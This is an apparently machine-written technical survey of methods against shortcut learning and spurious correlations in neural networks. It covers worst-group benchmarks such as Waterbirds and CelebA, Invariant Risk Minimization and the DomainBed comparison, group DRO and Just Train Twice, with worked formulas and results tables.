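# Methods for mitigating shortcut learning and spurious correlations

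## What a shortcut is and how methods against it are tested

Shortcut learning happens when a neural network learns a rule that works on its training data but fails elsewhere. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual example of a network trained to tell cows from camels. Most of the cow photographs show green pasture and most of the camel photographs show desert, so the network can do well by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel". It then fails on a cow on a sandy beach, even if a person would find the picture easy.

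The link between grass and the label "cow" is a spurious correlation, meaning a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. A shortcut is a decision rule in the model that relies on such a correlation, here "green means cow". A core feature, such as the shape of the animal, is relevant to the label wherever people use the model. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) points out that much of the literature treats "spurious" and "shortcut" as near-synonyms. The distinction is useful, though, because most methods against shortcuts leave the correlation in the data and try to stop the model from relying on it.

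Shortcuts also occur in medical imaging. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, cite networks that were meant to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays but relied on metal tokens specific to particular hospitals. Such a token shows where the X-ray was taken, which doesn't help detect pneumonia in patients elsewhere.

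### Why ordinary training favours the shortcut

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization (ERM). It looks for the model f that makes the average loss over the n training examples as small as possible:

(1/n) × Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an input, yᵢ is its label, and the loss is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The formula doesn't distinguish core features from spurious ones. Suppose 90% of the cows stand on grass and 90% of the camels on sand. A rule that uses only the landscape then gets 90% of the training set right, and the average loss drops sharply once the network learns it. After that, the animal's shape can improve predictions only on the remaining 10%.

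A large network can get past 90% and fit every training example, including the exceptions, but it may do so by memorising the exceptions. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, using a toy problem with one core feature, one spurious feature on a larger scale, and 1,200 features of pure noise. The ERM model used the spurious feature to classify the ordinary examples and the noise to memorise the exceptions. Its training error was low, but it did badly on new exceptions because the memorised noise did not help classify them.

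Networks can learn a shortcut even when the core feature predicts the label better. Hermann and colleagues explain this by distinguishing a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily the network can extract it from the input). They generated data in which the core feature was right 90% of the time and the shortcut less often, then amplified the shortcut's signal. With enough amplification, networks relied on the shortcut despite its lower predictivity. Linear models were relatively free of this bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it, and extra depth made it stronger.

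In images, a feature's availability can depend simply on its size. When the two features were the colours of a circle and a square, a standard image network relied too heavily on the colour of whichever shape covered more pixels, even when that colour predicted the label less well. Backgrounds usually cover more pixels than the objects in front of them. The same team then took photographs of birds on misleading backgrounds and enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background or reduced the background's colour. Each change made the network better at recognising the bird.

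It is less clear how strong this bias is. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports an extreme form on synthetic data, where scrambling the simplest feature reduced the networks to chance accuracy and scrambling all the complex ones did no harm. Kirichenko and colleagues later found that a network's representation (the features that its last layer turns into a prediction) often still contains information about the core feature, so a network can encode that feature but make little use of it.

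More recent work has looked at timing and at the amount of data. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) shows that the part of a network's output driven by spurious features converges much faster than the part driven by core features, with a proof for a simplified model of early training. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the data. A rule p costs L(p) bits to write down, plus D(p) extra bits for each label that it predicts imperfectly, so with N training examples the total to minimise is

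L(p) + N × D(p)

The shortcut is cheap to write down and the core rule is expensive, but the core rule saves bits on every label. Rearranging, the core rule wins only once

N > (L(core) − L(shortcut)) / (D(shortcut) − D(core))

Suppose the core rule takes 10,000 more bits to encode than the shortcut but saves a tenth of a bit per label. The network then needs over 100,000 examples before the saving outweighs the extra bits. A stronger spurious correlation reduces the saving per label, so the network needs more examples before it switches to the core rule. In experiments on coloured digits, networks switched features in the order the theory predicts. More data may not solve the problem, though, because the theory also predicts that beyond some point a network will learn complicated cues specific to its training conditions, as these too eventually save more bits than they take to encode.

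### Groups, environments and worst-group accuracy

Average accuracy can hide a model's reliance on a shortcut, so researchers split the data into groups of examples that share a label and a value of the spurious feature. For example, if the labels are two animals and the spurious feature is one of two landscapes, there are four groups, including cows on sand. A minority group is a small group in which the spurious correlation does not hold. A group label records an example's group. Worst-group accuracy, the main score in this field, is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst.

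An environment, or domain, is data collected under one set of conditions, such as one hospital or one country. A single environment can contain all four groups. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine one country where 80% of the cows stand in green pasture and another where 90% do. The difference suggests that the link between cows and grass is unstable, but pooling and shuffling the photographs removes this evidence.

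### The four standard benchmarks

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) set up three of the four usual tests in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of water (sea or lake) or land (forest), so that 95% of the training birds appear on the background that matches their type. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the model must decide whether the hair is blond. In MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, the model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

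The task in the fourth, CivilComments, is to classify whether an online comment is toxic. Its ERM scores below come from *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021), and the other ERM scores come from Sagawa and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Label | Spurious feature | Training examples | Smallest group | ERM, average | ERM, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | water or land background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land | 97.3% | 60.0% |
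| CelebA | blond or not | gender | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | entailment, contradiction or neutral | negation word in the second sentence | 206,175 | 1,521 entailments with negation | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| CivilComments | toxic or not | mention of a demographic identity | 269,038 | 12,731 toxic comments without such a mention | 92.6% | 57.4% |

The correlations differ a good deal in strength. According to the group counts in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025), 24% of the women in CelebA's training set are blond, compared with 2% of the men. In MultiNLI, 76% of the pairs with a negation word are contradictions, compared with 30% of the rest. The correlation is weaker in CivilComments, where about 16% of comments that mention an identity are toxic, compared with 8% of the others. CivilComments has two versions.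 The group size in the table comes from a version with four groups, in which all identities count as one feature. The 57.4% is the lowest score over 16 overlapping groups, one for each pairing of eight identities with the two labels.

Waterbirds is small enough to work through by hand. A model that looked only at the background would get 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right, or 95%, and would score zero on both minority groups. Real ERM models do better than that. Liu and colleagues published the accuracy of theirs on each group, which makes it possible to see where the errors go:

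| Group | Training images | Share of training set | ERM accuracy | Points lost from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 99.3% | 0.5 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 73.3% | 1.0 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 96.3% | 0.8 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 72.6% | 0.3 |

The model misclassifies more than a quarter of the waterbirds on land, which lowers its average accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. The average is 97.3%, the same as in Sagawa and colleagues' experiment, where accuracy on the worst group was 60.0%. If that group was also the waterbirds on land, the 40% error rate on them lowered the average by less than half a point, and accuracy on everything else was 97.7%. Even zero accuracy on that group would have lowered the average by only 1.2 points.

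These averages depend on how the groups are weighted. The Waterbirds test set contains as many landbirds on water as on land, and as many waterbirds on land as on water, so that there are enough rare cases to measure. Sagawa and colleagues therefore weight each group's test accuracy by its share of the training set. Without this weighting, the model in the table above would average about 86%. The lack of weighting is probably why *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports an average accuracy of 84.1% for ERM, with 69.1% on the worst group. Averages from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

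### A baseline that moves

Worst-group scores for plain ERM vary even more. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues report 60.0% for a model trained to convergence with standard settings and 6.7% for one they stopped after one pass through the data. Liu and colleagues report 72.6%, and Kirichenko and colleagues report 74.9%. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings, kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set (data held back from training to compare settings), and got 85.5%. On CelebA, the same procedure gave 79.7%, nearly double the 41.1% in the table.

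These models used no special method and differed in model selection, which is the choice of hyperparameters and training length. That choice also changed the amount of regularization, meaning any measure that keeps a model from fitting its training data perfectly, such as a weight penalty or early stopping. A new method that beats 60.0% on Waterbirds may therefore have beaten only a poorly tuned baseline. A fair comparison uses an ERM model tuned with the same effort and the same validation data.

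The benchmarks have weaknesses. Waterbirds contains some wrong labels, as Hill and colleagues note. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best methods on one benchmark can do poorly on another, and that some benchmarks do not meaningfully measure a method's merit. They advise practitioners to use the benchmark that most resembles their own problem. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) criticizes the standard tests for covering narrow tasks and assuming that someone already knows the groups. It tested large vision-language models, which take in both pictures and text, on a broader set of images. The best scored 37.9%, so bigger models have not eliminated the problem. Researchers still rely on the older tests. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (October 2026)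 uses Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, and its results table has a column for the group labels each method requires.

### What the user must already know

That column matters as much as the scores because a training set alone does not show which of its correlations will stop holding on new data. Someone has to supply that knowledge, so each method should also be judged by what its user must already know.

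Invariant Risk Minimization requires the user to know which environment, or set of conditions, each training example came from, but not to name the spurious feature. Group distributionally robust optimization requires group labels for all the training data. Labeling can take a lot of work, since in CivilComments every comment must be checked for every identity it might mention. Just Train Twice and the standard form of last-layer retraining need group labels only for a validation set, which in Waterbirds means 1,199 images instead of 4,795. Some kinds of data augmentation need no group labels, but the user has to know which feature is spurious to alter it.

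Group labels in the validation set are an easily overlooked source of information. When Idrissi and colleagues selected their models by average validation accuracy, without group labels, ERM's worst-group accuracy fell by 15.6 points on average over the four benchmarks, and every other method they tested lost at least 10 points. Labelling a small set takes little work, but as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, whoever labels it must first know about the spurious correlation and define the groups to match.

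## Invariant Risk Minimization and the DomainBed comparison

Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM) uses differences between environments to identify unstable correlations. Arjovsky and colleagues aim to find a network representation Φ for which the same classifier w, applied on top of Φ, is optimal in every environment.

In the earlier example of two countries, one has a larger share of its cows on grass. If the representation includes the landscape, the best classifier for that country gives more weight to grass than the best classifier for the other, so no single classifier is best in both. One classifier can be best in both if the representation includes only the animal's shape. For the usual loss functions, requiring one classifier to be best in every environment amounts to requiring that examples with the same representation have the same average label in every environment.

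### A worked example

The IRM paper illustrates the idea with three variables:

X₁ = noise with variance σ²

Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

The task is to predict Y from a weighted sum of X₁, which is a cause of Y, and X₂, which is an effect of Y. There are two training environments, one with σ² = 10 and one with σ² = 20. Least-squares regression gives these weights:

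| Variables in the regression | Weights when σ² = 10 | Weights when σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ alone | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ alone | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 |

Only the regression on the cause, X₁, by itself has the same weight in every environment. Regressing on both variables gives weights of 1/(σ² + 1) on X₁ and σ²/(σ² + 1) on X₂, which change with the environment.

ERM still uses X₂ because it predicts Y very accurately in the training data. The mean squared error is below 1 with both variables, but 10 or 20 with X₁ alone. Predictions based on X₂ fail when X₂ changes for some reason other than Y. If X₂ is always one million in a new environment, the rule with weights 0.09 and 0.91 predicts that Y is about 909,000, although Y is still close to zero. The rule that uses only X₁ works as well as before.

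### From the idea to IRMv1

Write Rᵉ for the average loss in environment e. IRM is then the following problem:

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to: w minimises Rᵉ(w∘Φ) in every training environment e

The first line is ordinary training on all environments together. The second line is the invariance condition. It makes the problem very hard to solve, because checking any candidate representation means solving a separate optimisation problem for each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore propose a practical version, IRMv1:

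minimise Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ × ‖∇w Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖² ] over Φ, with the gradient taken at w = 1

In IRMv1, Φ is the whole network and outputs the prediction, and the classifier w is a single number that multiplies this output. Fixing w at 1 loses nothing, since the network can absorb any other multiplier. The gradient ∇w Rᵉ(w·Φ) is the slope of the loss in environment e as w moves away from 1. If the slope is positive, scaling the predictions down would reduce the loss in that environment, and if it is negative, scaling them up would. A slope of zero means that w = 1 is the best multiplier there. The penalty squares the slope so that positive and negative slopes both increase it. λ sets the weight of invariance relative to accuracy, and with λ = 0 IRMv1 is the same as ERM.

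The penalty works as intended in the worked example. If the network predicts 0.952 × X₂, the best use of X₂ alone when σ² = 10, the penalty is zero in that environment but about 3.3 in the other. Only two weighted sums of X₁ and X₂ have zero penalty in both environments. One is X₁ with a weight of 1, and the other always predicts zero. Always predicting zero gives twice the squared error of using X₁, so the loss term rules it out.

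### How many environments the theorem needs

Arjovsky and colleagues prove a guarantee for the linear case. They assume that the label is a linear function of hidden core features plus zero-mean noise that is independent of those features. The input is a linear mixture of the core features and other features, which may correlate with the label in any way, and the core features must be recoverable from the mixture. The environments must also differ enough from one another, a condition the paper calls linear general position.

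Let d be the number of input variables and r the rank of the representation (roughly, the number of independent features it keeps). If a representation satisfies the invariance condition in

d − r + d/r

such training environments, it satisfies the condition in all environments. With 100 input variables and a representation of rank 10, that means 100 environments. Few datasets have so many. The paper itself calls the theorem pessimistic, since two environments were often enough in its experiments. They are enough in the worked example too, where the formula gives three. For nonlinear networks, the authors could not prove a similar result.

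### Colored MNIST

The paper's main test of a neural network uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Digits from 0 to 4 get the label 0 and digits from 5 to 9 get the label 1, and then a random 25% of the labels are flipped. A model that predicts the label from the digit alone can therefore be right only 75% of the time. Each image is also coloured red or green. The colour disagrees with the label 20% of the time in one training environment and 10% in the other, so during training it predicts the label better than the digit does. In the test environment, the colour disagrees with the label 90% of the time.

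| Model | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on images without colour | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant model | 75% | 75% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% |

ERM does far worse than guessing in the test environment because it relies on colour. IRM's accuracy is about 17 points lower than ERM's in training but about 50 points higher in the test environment, where it is 6 points below that of a model given no colour information.

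However, this comparison favoured IRM. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the original experiment chose IRM's hyperparameters partly by accuracy in the test environment, but chose ERM's arbitrarily. They reran both methods 100 times with random hyperparameters, using squared loss. IRMv1 still had a much lower test loss than ERM, but the IRMv1 run that looked best on the training environments did worse in the test environment than a model that always outputs zero.

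### Objections to the theory

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, studied a model with invariant features, whose relation to the label is the same in every environment, and environmental features, whose relation to the label varies. When the input is a linear mixture of the two, IRM finds the best invariant rule if there are more training environments than environmental features; otherwise, the best solution to IRM's objective relies on environmental features.

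A combination of environmental features passes IRM's test if its best weight is the same in every training environment. Each environment adds one equation that the combination must satisfy, and each environmental feature adds one adjustable coefficient. With 50 environmental features and 10 environments, the coefficients outnumber the equations, so many combinations pass. Adding one of these combinations to the invariant features also lowers the training loss, so IRM selects the resulting predictor over one that uses only the invariant features.

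In the nonlinear case, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a rule that uses only invariant features in the regions where nearly all the training data lie, and behaves like ERM everywhere else. So few training examples fall outside those regions that IRM's penalty is almost zero. In a test environment far from the training ones, almost every example falls outside those regions, and the rule does no better than ERM. If the environmental correlations reverse strongly enough, it gets about 97.5% of the examples wrong. This proves that IRM's objective does not exclude such a rule, but not that training would find it. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that ERM should also do well if the training environments cover the likely test environments.

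Kamath and colleagues show that IRMv1 can fail even on a problem with two binary inputs, one for the digit and one for the colour. IRMv1 finds the invariant rule with the error rates of Colored MNIST, but fails when the digit is wrong 10% of the time and the colour is wrong 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other. When the colour is wrong 90% of the time in the test, the squared loss (halved, as in their definition) is 0.18 for the full version of IRM, 0.28 for ERM and 0.38 for IRMv1 with a very large λ. Adding more training environments does not help if the colour is wrong less than 28% of the time in each.

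IRMv1 fails here because it checks only whether multiplying all the predictions in each environment by a constant would lower the loss. A rule can pass this check if its overconfidence on some inputs cancels out its underconfidence on others. In this example, the failure affects only confidence, since all three rules make the same yes-or-no decisions. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on a version of Colored MNIST with these error rates, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss.

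Even the full version of IRM can select a rule that does worse in new environments. Kamath and colleagues give an example with two invariant rules. One has a loss of 0.47 in every environment, and the other has a loss of 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ varies between environments. If θ is negative in all the training environments, IRM selects the second rule, which is worse wherever θ is positive. The difference is at most 0.03 here, but the example shows that an invariant rule's loss can still vary between environments.

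Finite data also make the invariance condition too strict. If the digit predicts the wrong label 24.5% of the time in one sample and 25.5% in another, no useful rule is exactly invariant, and strictly applying the condition leaves only the rule that always predicts zero. IRMv1 can tolerate this sampling noise if λ is not too large, but there is no established way to choose λ without test data.

### The DomainBed comparison

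The most influential evidence against IRM in practice came from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), who had also co-written the IRM paper. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* introduced DomainBed, a test suite for comparing methods for domain generalization, which means training on several domains and predicting in a new one. The first version had nine algorithms, including ERM, IRM and group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which gives more weight to domains with larger errors. It also had seven image datasets, including Colored MNIST. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out each domain in turn as the unseen test domain. They tried 20 random hyperparameter settings for every algorithm and test domain and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

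They also compared three ways of choosing among the 20 settings:

- **Training-domain validation** picks the model with the best accuracy on held-out data from the training domains.
- **Leave-one-domain-out validation** withholds each training domain in turn, and picks the settings that do best on the withheld domains.
- **Test-domain validation** picks the model with the best accuracy on data from the test domain. The authors call this an oracle and do not consider it a valid benchmark, since a real user would have no such data.

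Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) published a larger version under the same title, with fourteen algorithms and 58,000 models. The table gives accuracy in per cent for both versions.

| Model selection | Version | ERM, average | IRM, average | Group DRO, average | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 2020 | 67.0 | 66.0 | 65.5 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Training domains | 2021 | 66.6 | 65.4 | 64.8 | 51.5 | 52.0 |
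| Leave one domain out | 2020 | 63.8 | 62.9 | 61.8 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Leave one domain out | 2021 | 63.2 | 62.0 | 62.7 | 36.7 | 40.3 |
| Test domain | 2020 | 68.9 | 69.2 | 68.4 | 58.5 | 70.2 |
| Test domain | 2021 | 68.7 | 66.9 | 67.9 | 57.8 | 67.7 |

With training-domain validation, neither IRM nor group DRO beat ERM on average in either version. Most of IRM's one-point deficit in 2020 came from one dataset, DomainNet, where IRM scored 35.7% and ERM scored 41.2%. The published paper concludes that no algorithm beat ERM by more than one point under any selection method. But in its own results, CORAL, which matches feature statistics across domains, beat ERM by 1.8 points under leave-one-domain-out validation. The paper found no statistically significant improvement over ERM.

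IRM's scores on Colored MNIST depend heavily on model selection. In the 2020 version, IRM scored 51.8% when tuned on the training domains and 70.2% when tuned on the test domain. These are averages over three test domains, so they are not comparable with the 66.9% in the original paper. The difficult case is when the reversed environment is the test domain. Colour then agrees with the label 85% of the time in the validation data, while a model that ignores colour can be right only 75% of the time. Training-domain validation therefore rejects models in which IRM's penalty has worked and picks ones that rely on colour. A model that scored about 73% in each of the two easier cases and 10% in the difficult one would average 52%.

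Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a rule for model selection is incomplete. Model selection is a serious problem for IRM, because choosing by validation accuracy in the training domains will favour models that use a shortcut whenever the shortcut is more accurate there. The user needs either some data from an environment where the correlation fails or another reason to accept a model with lower validation accuracy.

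The DomainBed paper cautions that a claim that a method does not beat ERM holds only for the settings tested, and that better implementations of some methods might beat it. The paper's ERM baseline was also stronger than earlier ones, partly because it used a larger network, which added 3.7 points. The paper also questions whether some of the datasets are realistic or even solvable, since there may be no reason to expect a network trained on photographs to recognise cartoons.

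IRM targets correlations that change between environments, but most of DomainBed provides little evidence about whether it can remove them. The 2020 version notes that Colored MNIST is the only one of the seven datasets in which the domain changes how images relate to labels. In the other six, the images look different across domains, but the right label for a given image probably stays the same. This defense of IRM fits the 2020 results, in which IRM with test-domain validation beat ERM by 11.7 points on Colored MNIST and trailed it by about 1.8 points on average over the other six. However, because Colored MNIST is artificial, these results do not show that IRM works on natural images with unstable correlations.

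### When invariance can be learned

Later work has tried to explain why IRM helps in some cases but not others. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (Yoshida and Slavakis, 2025) proves that if a model's total training loss is at most δ, its IRMv1 penalty in each environment is at most 2Lδ, where L measures how quickly the slope of the loss can change. When the loss is already close to zero, changing the multiplier w cannot reduce it much, so the slope must be small. A large network that fits its training data almost perfectly will therefore have a small IRMv1 penalty even if it relies on a shortcut and has memorised the exceptions. The risk is greater when the training environments are similar, because a model can then use one shortcut to achieve a low loss in all of them.

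Their remedy is to calculate the penalty as if the environments were more extreme than they are. The method gives extra weight to the environment with the largest penalty and can give negative weight to the others. They report that it outperformed other variants of IRM on synthetic data and four image datasets. It still needs environments that differ somewhat, because it works by exaggerating existing differences.

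Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, ask when any method could succeed. They study a linear model with Gaussian data, in which k of the d dimensions are invariant and a number γ measures how much the spurious features shift between environments. If the relation between the spurious features and the label is the same in every environment, even unlimited data cannot identify the invariant dimensions. If it varies in enough different directions, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to

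k(d − k) / (number of environments × γ²)

Doubling the number of environments halves the data needed from each, while doubling the differences between them cuts that amount to a quarter. A few very different environments can therefore be more useful than many similar ones. In a synthetic experiment, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of invariant features that a method identified correctly from 20% to 100%.

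Even with enough data, finding the invariant feature may take too much computation. Zhou and colleagues also construct problems in which an exhaustive search finds this feature from a reasonable number of examples, but no efficient algorithm can, provided that a related problem is as hard as they assume. Two environments are enough to create such a case. This is a worst-case result, and they list conditions that make the task easier, such as having only a few relevant features or having spurious features whose correlation with the label visibly changes. They suggest that Colored MNIST, Waterbirds and CelebA roughly meet the last condition, while the subtler shifts in DomainBed may not.

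Their results on real images are harder to interpret. On Waterbirds, IRM's worst-group accuracy rose from 74% in the low-diversity setting to 86% in the high-diversity setting, but ERM's rose from 68% to 84%, so IRM's lead shrank from 6 points to 2. The high-diversity setting also removed the spurious bias that the environments had in common, which made the task easier for every method.

Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before using a method like IRM, practitioners measure how much each learned feature's correlation with the label varies between environments. If the correlations barely change, collecting data under different conditions will usually help more than collecting more data under the same conditions.

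## Group DRO and Just Train Twice: giving more weight to the examples a model fails on

IRM relies on a correlation that varies between environments. Group DRO can work with data from a single environment, provided that the data contain some exceptions to the shortcut and that someone has labelled the groups. Instead of the average loss over all examples, Sagawa and colleagues minimise the average loss of the worst group:

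minimise over f: the maximum over groups g of (1/n_g) × Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The sum runs over the n_g training examples in group g. Because each group has its own average, the 56 waterbirds on land count as much as the 3,498 landbirds on land. The loss on any mixture of the groups is a weighted average of the group losses, so it cannot exceed the worst group's loss. If the worst group's loss is low, the overall loss therefore stays low however the groups' proportions change. The model doesn't need group labels after training.

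### How the weights change during training

An earlier algorithm trained only on the group with the highest loss at each step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings. Their own algorithm gives every group a weight q_g and changes the weights gradually:

new q_g = old q_g × exp(η × loss of group g), rescaled so that the weights sum to 1

The step size η controls how fast the group weights change. After each weight update, an ordinary training step updates the network, with each group's loss multiplied by its weight.

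Suppose four groups start with equal weights of 0.25 and have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 2.0. With an illustrative step size of 1, group DRO multiplies their weights by 1.11, 1.11, 1.22 and 7.39. After rescaling, the weights are about 0.10, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.68, so most of the training signal now comes from the worst group. Step sizes are smaller in practice. With the step size of 0.1 that Idrissi and colleagues used, the worst group's weight would rise only to 0.29 in one update, but the increases compound for as long as its loss stays high. Tracking the group losses and weights adds less than 5% to the training time.

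### Why group DRO needs regularization

Sagawa and colleagues' main finding was that this objective alone often does little to improve worst-group test accuracy. The table gives this accuracy for three ways of training.

| Training | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, to convergence | ERM | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Standard, to convergence | Group DRO | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
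| Strong weight penalty | ERM | 21.3% | 37.8% | not reported |
| Strong weight penalty | Group DRO | 84.6% | 86.7% | not reported |
| Early stopping | ERM | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Early stopping | Group DRO | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

With standard training on CelebA, both methods classified at least 99.9% of the training images in every group correctly. Once a network fits its training data perfectly, every group's loss is close to zero, so there is no worst group left to improve. The errors on blond men appear only on new images.

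Regularization keeps the network from memorizing the exceptions, so it has to make some errors in training, and the objective determines which group those errors fall in. Under a strong weight penalty on CelebA, ERM's training accuracy on its worst group fell to 40.4%, while group DRO's was 93.4%. Regularization without group DRO lowered worst-group accuracy on both image datasets. Group DRO with early stopping lowered average accuracy by one to three points.

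Waterbirds is a partial exception, since group DRO gained 17 points there even with standard training. The penalties that worked were 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA, far above the usual 0.0001. A stronger penalty did not help on MultiNLI.

Even a regularized model generalizes less well on small groups. On Waterbirds, the gap between training and test accuracy was 15.4 points for the smallest group, waterbirds on land, and 1.0 for the largest, landbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant to tune. With C = 2, the best value on the validation set, this adds 0.27 to the smallest group's loss and 0.03 to the largest group's. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, and average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

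Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) explain mathematically why regularization matters so much in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*. Take a linear model with more parameters than training examples. Each training step adds a weighted sum of the training inputs to the parameters, and reweighting the examples changes only the weights in that sum. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one such sum fits every label, so any reweighting that brings the squared loss to zero produces the same model as ERM. In a test on six handwritten digits, ERM, fixed reweighting and group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

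Zhai and colleagues prove a similar result for very wide networks, and show that regularization helps only if it clearly lowers training performance. The theorems concern nearly unlimited width and endless training, so they do not rule out gains like the one on Waterbirds. But *Contextures* (2025) still warns that group DRO and reweighting overfit very easily.

### Is worst-case training only reweighting?

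Arjovsky and colleagues raised a more basic objection in the IRM paper. Their Proposition 2 concerns training that minimises the largest loss over environments. Under mild conditions, there are fixed non-negative weights λₑ for which the solution is also a stationary point of

Σₑ λₑ × Rᵉ(f)

When worst-case training reaches a minimum where several environments tie for the worst loss, no small change to the model can improve all of them at once. Some weighted average of their slopes is therefore zero, which makes the minimum a stationary point (a place where the slope is zero) of the weighted average loss. Worst-case training thus amounts to ERM on a reweighted dataset, and it cannot find an invariance that no reweighting would reveal.

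In their three-variable example, least squares gives X₂ a coefficient between 0.91 and 0.95 for every choice of the weights λₑ on the two training environments. The invariant rule gives X₂ a coefficient of zero.

Sagawa and colleagues aim only for robustness to new mixtures of known groups, not to conditions missing from the data, so this objection is to a stronger claim than theirs. How much this robustness achieves depends on how the user defines the groups. In Colored MNIST, colour predicts the label well in every mixture of the two training environments. If the groups are instead the four pairings of label and colour, giving them equal weight makes colour useless as a predictor. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* reports that group DRO with such groups reached 73.1% on the worst group, close to the ceiling of 75%, while ERM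 scored 3.4%. To define these groups, the user had to know that colour was the shortcut. The DomainBed comparison used domains as groups, so its version of group DRO was open to the objection.

Researchers also dispute whether group DRO does anything that fixed weights could not. Sagawa and colleagues constructed a non-convex problem (one whose loss has several separate valleys) in which the worst-case solution has a loss of 0.6 and every fixed weighting leads to a worst-case loss of 1.0. They also compared group DRO with sampling all groups equally often. Group DRO scored 91.4% against 88.0% on Waterbirds, 88.9% against 83.3% on CelebA and 77.7% against 64.8% on MultiNLI.

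Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, extend Proposition 2 to infinite families of distributions and to the local minima of non-convex losses. They also show that algorithms that work by raising weights miss a worst-case solution unless it is a local minimum of some weighted average of the losses. They conclude that, in practice, such an algorithm differs little from ERM on a well-chosen mixture. This is compatible with Sagawa and colleagues' results, because equal weights may not be the best choice, and group DRO is a way to find better ones.

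Słowik and Bottou point out a separate danger. If one group's photographs come from a bad camera, its loss will stay high whatever the model does, and worst-case training will worsen performance on all the other groups for tiny gains on that one. They recommend training a model on each group alone to find the lowest achievable loss, then subtracting that from the group's loss during joint training. If even these lowest losses are too high, group DRO cannot help, and the user needs better data or a different model.

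### Just Train Twice

Liu and colleagues wanted to avoid labelling the groups in the training set. Just Train Twice (JTT) uses a model's early errors as a rough substitute:

1. Train an ordinary ERM model for a limited number of passes through the data.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies, called the error set.
3. Make a new training set that contains each of these examples several times and every other example once.
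4. Train a second ERM model on the new set and discard the first.

The method assumes that a model learns the shortcut early and gets the exceptions wrong until it has had time to memorise them. On Waterbirds, the error set contained 87.5% of the worst group, waterbirds on land, or about 49 of 56 images. These made up 19.1% of the set, which therefore had about 257 images. Liu and colleagues also report how over-represented each group was, which can be used to estimate the rest of the set. The last column shows the effect of using 50 copies of each error, a number chosen for illustration.

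| Group | Training images | Images in error set | Share of original data | Share with 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | about 49 | 1.2% | 14% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | about 69 | 3.8% | 20% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | about 136 | 22.0% | 44% |
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | about 4 | 73.0% | 21% |

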